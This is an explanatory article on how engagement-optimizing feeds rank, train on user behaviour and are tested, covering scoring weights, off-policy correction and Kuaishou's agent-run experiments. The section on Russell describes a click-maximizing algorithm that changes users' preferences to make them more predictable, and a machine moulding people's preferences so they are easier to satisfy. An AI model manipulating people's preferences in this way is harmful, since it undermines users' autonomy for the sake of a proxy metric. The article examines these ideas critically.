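# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as selection scored by human behaviour

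## What feed ranking is and what it means to be scored by outcomes

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large set to show to a particular person. Facebook's News Feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix all depend on one. Social media platforms show the items as a feed, a list of posts that the user scrolls through from the top. *Feed ranking* means ordering the items a platform could show a user by a score computed for that user at that moment. The usual comparison is a *chronological feed*, which lists posts by time of posting.

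The order of posts matters because people see only some of them. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, a figure the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

Most platforms rank by predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, call this the dominant way of designing social media recommenders. They trace it to advertising, because platforms sell attention and user actions are a reliable sign of it. Narayanan explains it by what companies can measure. A company may want revenue, contented users or a good reputation, but it can't measure how showing a single post affects any of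 these, whereas it can measure whether the user tapped on the post. Engagement is therefore a *proxy*, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for a slower or unmeasured goal.

### From a large pool to an ordered feed

Running a platform's best models on every item would take too much computation, so large platforms narrow the pool in stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray) pieces together the pipeline they share from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items in forbidden categories. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, which may be millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. This step is crude because it must use little computation, and some platforms use a small model trained to imitate the large one that comes next. The large model scores each remaining item, and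 the platform sorts them by score. A final re-ranking step adjusts the list, because the model scores each item separately and could fill the top of the feed with ten posts about the same political dispute.

Facebook described its own version in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). Each user had more than a thousand candidate posts, mostly from friends, groups and pages since the last login, along with older posts the user had never reached and posts that friends had since started discussing. A lightweight model narrowed them to about 500, larger neural networks scored those, and a last pass broke up runs of the same kind of content, such as one video after another. All of this happened in the second or so the app took to load.

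The *candidate pool*, the set of items from which a feed could choose for one user at one moment, varies widely between products. Instagram's Explore tab shows posts from accounts the user does not follow. Rojas (2026), in *Explore tab sorting narrows 1,500 candidate posts down to just 100*, reports from a document published by Instagram's owner, Meta, that the system cuts 1,500 candidates to 100 before the final ranking. X, formerly Twitter, draws on the accounts a user follows and on a global collection of posts, then ranks the two sets together. On YouTube, nearly any video is eligible. The size of a pool also depends on the stage at which it is counted, since an earlier search has already selected Explore's 1,500 candidates.

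### The scoring formula

For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The platform then needs a single number to sort by, since the estimates often disagree: a user may be more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. The standard solution is a weighted sum, the *scoring formula*:

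score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …

Each P is a prediction learned from past behaviour. Each w is a weight that sets how much the platform counts the corresponding action. Some terms are expected quantities instead of probabilities. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces the leaked TikTok formula, which adds up the probabilities that the user will like, comment on and play the video, plus the expected playing time, each with its own weight. Weights can be negative for actions such as clicking "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram.

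Suppose a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's complaint about parking permits are competing for the top of someone's feed. That person is much more likely to like the photo and more likely to comment on or reshare the complaint, though comments and reshares are both rare.

| | Photograph | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| P(comment) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| P(reshare) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
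| Score with weights 1, 5, 5 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| Score with weights 1, 30, 30 | 0.120 | 0.160 |

If a comment or reshare counts for five likes, the photograph scores twice as high as the complaint. If it counts for thirty, the complaint ranks first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips when the weight on comments and reshares passes about 17. However accurate the predictions are, an engineer cannot use them to decide whether the weight should be above or below 17.

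In January 2018 Facebook reorganized News Feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked internal documents, lists the points for each interaction: 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

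Facebook used these points to measure its own success, and on Narayanan's reconstruction it also used them as weights in ranking. The system multiplied the predicted probability of each type of interaction by its points, added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. This adjustment seems redundant, because if users respond more to their friends, a model trained on their responses should already have learned it. Narayanan reads the multiplier as a deliberate preference for friends and family, which engineers added by hand even where it lost some short-term engagement. In the invented example, a closeness multiplier of 1.4 would raise the photograph's score to 0.168 and return it to first place.

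Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would reduce time spent on the site but improve users' well-being. According to documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, Facebook had another motive: comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The company's tests in August 2018 showed that the new formula had reduced time spent, as predicted, but had also slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted to suit the formula. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high. Assuming the comment weight stayed at 30, the complaint still scores slightly higher than the other invented post, 0.103 to 0.092.

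Weights vary between platforms and over time. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X published its working values on 13 August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists them as about 20 for copying a post's link; about 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message; 4 for a follow; 1 for a repost; and 0.5 for a like. A reply is therefore worth about ten likes. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply was worth 54 likes, based on figures relayed at the time by CSMaP, a New York University research centre.

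Each action adds its weight times its probability to a post's score, though headlines about these numbers tend to consider only the weight. People rarely copy links, and on X a 0.1% chance of a copied link adds 0.02 to a post's score, the same as a 4% chance of a like.

Milli and colleagues find that employees usually choose the weights, using user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, have instead let an algorithm tune the weights to raise one overriding measure, such as how many users come back. Either way, the weights need regular revision. For example, if designers enlarge the like button, more people press it, so each like means less.

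### How the targets changed

News Feed began in September 2006 with a very simple ranking system. Chris Cox, then a Facebook vice-president, recalled adjusting it with a colleague by "turning knobs", giving photos a little more weight or app stories a little less, in response to often angry emails from users. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, which reports the recollection, says EdgeRank came next. EdgeRank scored each story by affinity (how close the user was to the source), weight (what kind of item or action it was) and decay (how old it was), roughly multiplying affinity by weight and dividing by age. Engineers wrote the affinity rule and set the weights themselves, based on their own expectations, such as that photos would engage people more than text.

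Around the start of 2011 Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning. By August 2013 the model had as many as 100,000 weights, according to Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking engineers. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the model's predictions fit what users did, whereas people set the handful of weights in a scoring formula by hand. Backstrom said the model used a user's history to estimate the probability that the user would like a story and the probability that they would hide it. Nobody had to decide that photos should rank above text anymore, because the model could learn whether photos did better for a given user.

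X has gone furthest in this direction, or at least has been the most open about it. In January 2026 it announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules from its main feed. It said the predictions now came from a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the Grok language model. The final score was still a weighted combination of predicted actions.

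YouTube's history illustrates the choice of target more than the method. Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team's priority was views. Engineers used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. But users often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. A click showed that a title and thumbnail had attracted a viewer, and uploaders had learned to make thumbnails that drew clicks. In March 2012 the company changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and it later did the same for search. Misleading thumbnails then helped a video little, because a viewer who left after ten seconds added only ten seconds to its watch time.

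YouTube summed up the early result as "less clicking, more watching". It also told uploaders that the target was the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next, so trimming a video to raise its completion rate would gain nothing. Watch time did not remain the only target. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that in 2016 YouTube had changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

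### Selection by outcomes

Under EdgeRank, engineers decided how to weigh photos against text, and the ranking applied their decision. Newspaper editors laying out a front page and panels marking essays also choose by judging the candidates themselves. *Outcome-scored selection* is choosing among alternatives by what happened when they were tried in the world, rather than by the decision of a judge inside the system. A street trader does this by stocking more of whatever sold yesterday, without knowing why it sold.

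A feed is scored by outcomes indirectly. When it orders 500 posts, the user has not yet responded to any of them, so the order depends on predictions, and a prediction is itself a sort of internal judgement. The feed is still outcome-scored because the system learns to make these predictions from recorded responses and corrects them using later ones. Other parts of the system depend more on human judgement: employees choose most scoring weights by judgement and then check them against user behaviour in A/B tests, and they set moderation rules and limits on repeated content mostly by judgement. The feed is also scored only by the outcomes the platform records. If a user watches a video to the end and regrets it, that still counts as a good outcome when measured by watch time.

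Selecting by outcomes can find things no judge would have thought of, but it is hard to get enough outcomes when each trial is slow, noisy or expensive. This limit is the *slow-feedback bottleneck*. A drug trial, for example, may take years to show whether patients live longer, each patient is expensive, and one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the drug works. With a short video, the viewer provides feedback by swiping it away, often within seconds, and the platform doesn't have to pay for it.

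Engagement data is also noisy. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. A user might skip a video because it was boring or because the doorbell rang. Platforms make up for this noise by collecting many responses. Measuring a 1% response rate with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 10,000 showings. That many patients would make a very large drug trial, but 10,000 people are only one in every 200,000 users on a platform with two billion. Platforms also collect many responses from each person. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves responses to more than half a million of them.

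The amount of feedback available also influences which outcomes a platform selects for. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches rather than thumbs-ups or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Netflix moved from star ratings towards viewing records for a similar reason. Milli and colleagues formalize this reasoning in a model where a user does best if the weight on each action is proportional to its value-faithfulness (how much more often users take that action on an item they value than on one they don't) divided by the variance of the predictions for it. If surveys are twice as value-faithful as clicks, but so scarce that predictions of survey answers have four times the variance, then surveys should get half the weight of clicks, even if the designer cares only about the user.

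The same platforms still face the bottleneck when the outcome they want is slow to appear. If someone uses an app for six months and then decides that it has done them no good, the company has usually made many other changes by then, and most experiments can't run that long. But feedback on clicks, skips and minutes watched is so fast and plentiful that the bottleneck has largely gone for those outcomes, which is true of few other systems that select by real outcomes.

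## How billions of responses train and test a feed

Three nested loops connect users' behaviour to what a feed shows them. In the innermost loop, a model picks items from the candidate pool each time someone opens the app. In the middle loop, training uses people's responses to those items to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In the outer loop, engineers test competing versions of the model on live users and keep the one that does better.

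| Loop | What the platform chooses | Where the score comes from | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | Items for one user | A model's predictions | Milliseconds |
| Training | The model's parameters | Responses to items already shown | Minutes to days |
| Experimentation | Which model to keep | Behaviour of randomly assigned groups | Days to weeks |

### Serving in milliseconds

*TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender at LinkedIn that handles about 20,000 requests a second, each with 500 to 1,200 candidates. That comes to between 10 and 24 million predictions a second.

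Companies keep serving fast by doing as much of the work as possible before a request arrives. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early ranking stage for Instagram Reels that scores about 1,000 candidates in tens of milliseconds. The system computes an embedding for each video in advance, which is a list of numbers that represents the video to the model. When a request arrives, it looks up these numbers and combines them with the user's. LinkedIn's system processes a member's history in the background whenever new activity arrives, so it only has to compare the result with the candidates at request time.

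All these scores are predictions, and the platform can check its picks only afterwards, when the user watches, likes or scrolls on. To select purely by trial, it would have to show one person all 1,000 candidates and see which they liked best. At 20 seconds a video, that would take about five and a half hours for a single feed. Instead, the model predicts the user's response to every candidate in milliseconds, and the user sees only a few of the most promising.

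Each real response also improves many later guesses. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan reduces most engagement models to one question: how did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? If someone finishes a video about sourdough, training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other people and other baking videos, so predictions change even for users who will never see that video.

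Yandex Music's engineers went further with Sona, which chooses songs for smart speakers. A large "teacher" model learns from a year of listening logs, and the smaller model that serves users learns to copy its scores (*Sona Technical Report*, 2026). The teacher also scores tracks that the small model proposes during training, whether or not anyone has heard them. These extra scores made the small model a better copy of the teacher without adding much evidence about listeners. Its top ten overlapped with the teacher's by 57%, against 30% when it trained only on tracks from the logs, but its accuracy at ordering tracks by listeners' real engagement rose only from 0.587 to 0.589.

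### Training in minutes to days

Standard machine-learning tools used to keep training and serving separate. Engineers trained a model on stored logs and deployed it, and the model then stayed fixed until the next round of training. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, TikTok's owner, connected training and serving in a system it used in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses.

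One queue in Monolith records user actions, and another records the features, the facts the model used for each prediction. A program called a joiner matches the two by request and turns each pair into a training example. The training machines learn from these examples as they arrive and send updated parameters to the serving machines every few minutes. The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy that often, so each update contains only the embeddings that have changed. These updates are small because few users and items appear in any short period. The layers that all predictions share change more slowly, so the training machines send them less often.

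Sona's training loop takes somewhat longer. A model trained on a listener's skip reaches users a median of 45 minutes after the skip, and 60 minutes after it at the 99th percentile. The system waits at least 15 minutes to collect the rest of the listening session and delivers new parameters every 10 minutes. Processing and queues account for most of the remaining time. The teacher updates only once every 24 hours.

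A skip can affect the next song much sooner than that, because the model takes the listener's recent history as an input. Yandex writes new events straight into a profile that covers the past 72 hours. The model can therefore react to an action before training has changed its parameters.

New items need quick updates too, because a model trained only on last week's logs would have no responses to anything posted since. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that over half of the recommended content on Instagram Feed was less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. On Instagram Reels, fresh video embeddings used to take about five minutes to reach the serving model, and Na and colleagues cut the delay to about 20 seconds.

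Many companies still retrain more slowly. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites industrial reports of pipelines that take hours to days from end to end and run on fixed schedules, which engineers chose because they were predictable. Other systems update at several speeds. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the serving machines make small adjustments within the hour and copy the full set of parameters every hour. Engineers retrain from scratch after days or weeks, for instance when they change the model's architecture.

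### How many responses there are

Narayanan's half a million responses from one TikTok user work out to about 360 a day, if the average video lasts 20 seconds. Narayanan estimates that there are around 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) records for all users. That total would require about two billion people with equally long histories, so it is best read as a rough upper estimate.

Zuckerberg said on Meta's July call that 3.6 billion people used at least one of the company's apps each day. If each of them saw 100 ranked items, Meta would record 360 billion outcomes a day, counting skips, or about 4 million a second. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the true number varies enormously, since some people only send WhatsApp messages and others watch hundreds of Reels. If 1% of the items drew a like, comment or other action, that would be 3.6 billion actions a day. A model on Sona's ten-minute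 schedule would have 2.5 billion new outcomes to learn from at each update, including 25 million actions.

Most of this work can run in parallel because different users' requests don't depend on each other, and a model can score all the candidates in a request at once. Yandex trains its live model and possible replacements side by side on the same stream of events. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes a system that sends one stream to the live models and saves it every hour so that engineers can train experimental models on it later.

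Some steps have to happen in order, however many users there are. A person's response to the fifth video may depend on the first four. Each training update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. An engineer who wants to build on a live test has to wait for its result. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, tested a new system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. One of their measures was how many users remained active on day 7, which takes a week to find out even with a billion users.

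The loops therefore differ in how many successive steps they can take. A model that updates every ten minutes makes more than 52,000 updates a year. Engineers can run 26 live tests in a year if each takes two weeks and builds on the one before.

### What more data does not fix

Platforms record responses only to the items they show. LinkedIn's system makes a prediction for every candidate, but Xu and colleagues point out that only the items members saw provide direct feedback for training. If a feed shows 10 of 1,000 candidates, 99% of the predictions for that request go unchecked.

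The unchecked predictions are also mostly low ones. If a model wrongly predicts that someone dislikes folk music, it shows them none and never gets the response that would correct the mistake, even if it collects a billion more responses to pop songs. Data from similar users may help, but the same model also selected what those users saw.

A post's position in the feed distorts the responses it gets. People pay more attention to the top, and Narayanan gives the example of a user who engages with the first, third and sixth posts out of ten. Engineers have to work out how much of this engagement is due to the posts themselves and how much to their positions. Suppose two posts each get clicks from 4% of the people who look at them, but everyone looks at the first position and only a quarter of people look at the tenth. If one post always appears first and the other always tenth, their recorded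 click rates will be 4% and 1%. With more data, the platform would measure this false difference more precisely.

Some responses also arrive late. Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, as Liu and colleagues note, and by then the features behind the original prediction may have changed. Monolith keeps the old features on disk to match them with the purchase. Systems that wait longer catch more late responses, but their models stay out of date for longer.

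The balance between responses and non-responses causes a smaller problem, which engineers can correct exactly. Most items get no response, so engineers often discard many of these negative examples before training. If the true response rate is 1% and they keep one negative in ten, the rate in the training data rises to about 9.2%, and the model learns this inflated rate. Monolith corrects for it by adjusting the log-odds of each prediction. In this example, subtracting the logarithm of 10 brings the estimate back to 1%. The scoring formula multiplies each probability by a weight, so if engineers kept different fractions of negatives for likes and comments, uncorrected predictions would change how much likes count relative to comments, just as changing the weights would.

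### Exploration and reweighting

A platform can get responses to neglected items only by showing them. *Exploration* means showing some items partly to learn how users respond, even when the model predicts that another item would do better. The platform gives up some engagement now to make better predictions later. According to Narayanan, TikTok explores a lot.

Kuaishou builds exploration into its candidate pool. Wang and colleagues divide a fixed number of places in the pool between a general route and routes for watch time, shares and new content. The new-content quota gives recent uploads a chance to reach the ranking model before they have collected many responses.

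New items can drop out of a feed for technical reasons. At Instagram Reels, the early ranking stage used to make predictions for only 96% of items. Some items without an embedding got a fixed negative score, which in practice left them unranked, so they had little chance of getting the responses that would have helped them. Na and colleagues solved this by having the model also use general attributes such as the author and topic. The model can now make a reasonable first prediction for a video by a familiar author even if nobody has watched it.

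A large platform can test many new posts with a small share of its showings. In the Meta illustration, 1% of showings would be 3.6 billion a day. If each new post got 10,000 of them, the platform could measure the response rates of 360,000 posts a day.

Engineers can also correct for how an older model chose the items in the logs. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes doing this for YouTube, where the system chose from many millions of videos. REINFORCE is a training method that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It assumes the model being trained made those choices. YouTube's logs came from earlier versions of the recommender, so they contained responses only to videos those versions had selected.

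*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of the problem. It has ten items, numbered 1 to 10, and each earns a reward equal to its number. The old system showed the lowest-reward items most often. The table gives four of the ten.

| Item | Reward | Share of showings in the log | Reward × share | Uncorrected model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 0.18 | 4.5% |
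| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 0.55 | 13.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 9.1% | 0.55 | 13.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 0.18 | 4.5% |

The uncorrected model chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It picks the middling items most often, and the best item no more often than the worst.

The old system showed item a with probability β(a), the new model shows it with probability π(a), and its reward is r(a). Training on the raw log maximizes the sum of β(a) × r(a) × log π(a), which is highest when π(a) is proportional to β(a) × r(a). The correction multiplies each example by π(a)/β(a). The β terms then cancel, and training increases the new model's average reward, the sum of π(a) × r(a). That average is highest when the model always picks item 10.

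A feed shows several items at once, so the method has a "top-K" part that favours several good items instead of only the best one. In a second simulation, one item earned a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the first item, while the top-K version, set for two places, split it roughly 60 to 40 between the two good ones.

Reweighting is less reliable for items the old system rarely showed, because it gives their few responses large weights, which amplify any noise. If the old system never showed an item, there are no responses to reweight, and only exploration can help. Large weights become a bigger problem when engineers train on whole sessions. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), the weight for a series of choices is the product of the ratios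 at each step. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the session gets a weight of 1,024.

### Experimentation in days to weeks

Engineers can test a new model offline by checking how well it predicts responses in stored logs. This takes few resources and puts no users at risk. But the logs cover items that an earlier system chose, and a new model may choose others. To find out how people respond to those items, a platform has to show the items to users, usually in an A/B test.

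*AgentX* (2026), by the AgentX Team at Kuaishou, describes the steps of a live test. The platform first gives the new version to a small share of traffic and watches for faults. It then compares groups of users on a main measure and on guardrails, which are other measures that the change should not damage. Where it has earlier data on the same users, it uses a statistical method called CUPED to remove differences that their past behaviour predicts. The platform then decides whether to keep the change, discard it or extend the test.

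These tests need a lot of data because most improvements to a mature feed are small. Suppose a new model raises time spent by 0.1%, and the standard deviation of time spent across users equals the mean. For a reliable test, the usual formula sets the size of each group at 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, which is 16 million users without CUPED. A service with 320 million users could run ten such tests on separate people.

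Platforms can run more tests by putting the same person in several at once, provided that the changes don't interfere. Two tests that need different values of the same setting can't share users. Cost can also limit a test's size. When Yandex tested its large teacher model directly on listeners, the model was expensive to run, so each version got 5% of users, which reduced the test's statistical power.

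### AI agents that run the experiments

Engineers have traditionally written each new model, launched the test and interpreted the results themselves, which the AgentX Team say often takes weeks. Kuaishou has now given much of this work to AI agents in a system called AgentX. In its first version, separate agents proposed changes, wrote the code and judged the A/B tests, and people reviewed their work along the way. Over three weeks, the agents produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went into live tests and 10 did well enough to launch.

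Each AgentX worker ran about 12 experiments at a time, while an engineer ran 1.5. Engineers' ideas were better on average, with 5.1% reaching launch compared with 2.7% of the agents' ideas. Of the 268 ideas that failed review, 64.7% needed a setting that was unavailable, typically because another experiment was using it, so most rejections had little to do with the quality of the idea.

New model designs go through an offline filter first. In a separate study, the agents set up 214 experiments that combined techniques from published papers, and 180 finished. On public datasets, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's production model. The company sent 22 to live tests, where 5 did better than the existing system, and it launched 2.

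In September 2026, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues at Kuaishou described a successor, AgentX-Model, in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*. Its Research Agent reads papers and past results and writes a proposal, which a second process checks. A Model Agent then writes the code, trains the model and revises it over several rounds. Both agents ran on the language model GLM-5.2. In about 25 days they completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 of these (88%) beat the business baseline in offline tests.

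The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item that got a response than to a randomly chosen item that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the business setting that accounted for 527 of the experiments, the best model raised AUC from 0.774 to 0.797.

Yang and colleagues warn that the 88% is not a success rate, because many experiments started from a model that had already beaten the baseline and could make it slightly worse while still counting among the 560. A stricter test is whether an experiment beat every earlier model it built on. In the main setting, 7 of 77 follow-up experiments passed this test, as did 5 of 120 that combined earlier results. In another setting, where engineers had already tuned the baseline heavily, only 19 of 47 experiments beat the baseline.

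Random variation could also account for some of the smaller gains. The researchers counted any improvement above one millionth, yet repeated runs of identical code in the main setting had a standard deviation of 0.0022. They also judged each experiment by its best round. If a new model were only as good as the baseline, three rounds would give it a 7 in 8 chance of coming out ahead at least once. Noise can't explain the largest gain in the main setting, which was more than ten standard deviations, but the largest gain in the heavily tuned setting was only 1.6 standard deviations.

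Progress also slowed. The researchers followed 453 proposals in the main setting over 16 days. The best AUC reached 0.7972 by day 6, rose by less than 0.0002 more by day 11 and then stayed the same. More elaborate ways of choosing the next experiment brought no consistent benefit. When the researchers replayed the recorded experiments and allowed 20 picks, random choice did about as well as the agents.

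A better AUC doesn't guarantee a better feed. One of the agents' models raised AUC from 0.774 to 0.779, but staff found that it overestimated how often users would respond. AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions, so it doesn't measure this kind of error. The agents' repair removed about 23% of the remaining offline error but lost much of the gain in AUC. The researchers report gains in live A/B tests, but only from the five latest launch reviews, which don't show how many of the 560 models would have helped.

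Agents have made candidates much faster to produce. AgentX-Model took a median of 34 minutes to write a proposal, not counting any wait for training, and completed about 25 experiments a day. Li said that agents at Meta were also helping to test ranking changes. The AgentX Team already sees online tests and launch review, rather than coding or offline accuracy, as the main bottleneck for new models. More agents can fill the queue for live tests faster, but they don't add users to test on or shorten a week-long test.

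## Three views of how strong feed ranking is

Researchers who agree on how feeds work still disagree about how powerful they are. Some regard a feed as a strong optimizer that acts on the user and finds whatever raises its score. Others think a feed predicts any one person's behaviour poorly and gets its power from large numbers of users. A third group thinks feeds are very good at anything a platform can measure within seconds, but have no special advantage where results take months.

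### Optimizers that act on people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the boldest case in *Human Compatible* (2019). He starts from the premise that companies typically design content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the platform shows. An algorithm can raise that probability by showing people things they already like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. When a user's clicks are easy to predict, the platform can fill the feed with items they are likely to click on, and earn more.

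Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will learn to modify its environment, which here is the user's mind. From these premises he concludes that feeds will push people towards extremes. He lists the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracies and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

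A feed can get more clicks from a user whose clicks are easier to predict. Suppose half the posts in a candidate pool lean left and half lean right, and a user clicks on 5% of each. The feed gets a 5% click rate whichever it shows. If the user starts clicking on 9% of the left-leaning posts and 1% of the right-leaning ones, their average click rate across the pool is still 5%, but a feed that shows only left-leaning posts gets 9%.

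A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or responds to, caused by what the system showed. If the shift in the example takes 100 posts and the user clicks on only 4% of them, the feed loses one click over those posts and recovers it within the next 25. A model that optimizes only the next response would never show the 100 posts, because each is less likely to be clicked than the alternative. Only *long-horizon training*, which trains a system to maximize the sum of a user's future responses, rewards showing them.

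Most of the ranking models described so far predict the response to the next item, so Russell's claim that the algorithm learns to change minds needs some support. A/B testing might provide it. If one version happens to make people more predictable, its users will click more by the end of the test, and the company will keep it without knowing why, even if no model planned the effect. But this process is slow, because a company can build on only a few dozen tests a year. A two-week test would also miss any shift that doesn't raise clicks within two weeks.

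The political premise is less secure. Russell supports it by remarking that it is hard to imagine which articles only die-hard centrists would click on. But a devoted angler is predictable too. If a feed gains from predictability, it could gain as much by turning people into anglers as into extremists. Russell's conclusion about democracy requires that people be especially easy or profitable to move toward extremes, which doesn't follow from the logic of optimization alone.

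Russell thinks these algorithms matter because they influence billions of people while pursuing the wrong objective, even though they aren't clever. Russell calls the result a foretaste of what more intelligent machines would do with a badly chosen goal. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) raises the more general worry that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to comply with existing power structures.

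### A small loss for very many people

Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, also see feeds as powerful optimizers, but their argument can hold even if the effect on each person is much weaker. They wrote for effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort would do the most good. Their premises are that popular recommenders maximize numbers such as clicks and time spent, that these numbers correlate only weakly with what users care about, and that thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power go into raising them.

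Vendrov and Nixon base their estimate of the harm on how much time people spend on these platforms. Facebook users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube reported more than a billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. They use a figure of 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time each year. If that time is 1% worse than it would be with a recommender that served users' values, the loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. For someone who spends two hours a day on feeds, 1% is about seven hours a year.

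The 1% is an assumption that Vendrov and Nixon call conservative, though they could easily imagine the total being a hundred times larger or smaller. They also opened with claims that recommenders damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalize people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that their links were mostly news articles or didn't bear on recommenders. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for these harms was "quite weak and speculative".

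Vendrov and Nixon's main argument, which doesn't depend on those harms, is that they think building an "aligned" recommender would also help with aligning far more capable AI. Researchers could test methods on millions of people and learn quickly which ones failed. An "aligned" recommender, in their sense, gives people what they would want if they had more information and time to think, rather than what they want in the moment. It might let users describe a goal such as getting fit, or show them a monthly summary of how they spent their time and ask how they would like to spend it.

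They also consider why companies haven't already built such a recommender if it would make users better off. They argue that the research is difficult and risky, and that any one company would capture only part of the benefit. They guess that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring widespread adoption forward by about three years. They also recognize the danger that a system able to reduce a user's anger could increase it.

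Shah had a more basic doubt. Without a specific problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change to a feed would help or harm, however many people it reached. The billions of hours that Vendrov and Nixon cite therefore weaken their case, because scale increases the harm from a bad change as well as the benefit from a good one.

### Poor guesses about individuals, good ones about crowds

Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers a different account of where the power lies. It begins with the engagement rate, which is the likelihood that a user engages with a recommended post. The rate is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan attributes these low rates to people being "just not that predictable" rather than to the algorithms, and says users don't mind a bad recommendation when they can dismiss it with a swipe.

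Narayanan also argues that the algorithms have no special insight into human weakness. Social media companies employ hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise mainly helps with app design. The ranking models detect patterns in behaviour and have no common sense. Narayanan gives the example of ads with images of earwax and toenail fungus, which spread because a few people click on them out of morbid curiosity. Ads get so few clicks that even a click rate of 0.1% counts as a success, and the system doesn't record the people who left in disgust.

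Narayanan argues that feeds this imprecise can still have large effects in the aggregate. A feed can identify a post that will appeal to many people, and it can find the scattered few who want videos about restaurants in Princeton, even if it usually mispredicts whether a particular person will tap on a particular post.

Narayanan suggests that if one of a creator's posts is 10% more engaging than another, the platform may compound the difference until the more engaging post has a hundred times the reach. For instance, if both posts start with the same audience and the more engaging one gains 10% on the other in each round of recommendation, it will have 97 times the other's audience after 48 rounds. In a study of TikTok that Narayanan cites, the top fifth of an account's videos got 76% of its views, and its most popular video had on average 64 times as many views as its median video.

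Sharing between users can make the results even less proportionate to the size of the change. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then made users less likely to see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it to about a tenth. Epidemics have similar thresholds. If each person who shares a post leads an average of 1.2 others to share it, the post keeps spreading. A 10% cut lowers that average to 1.08, which is still enough, but a 20% cut lowers it to 0.96 and the post dies out.

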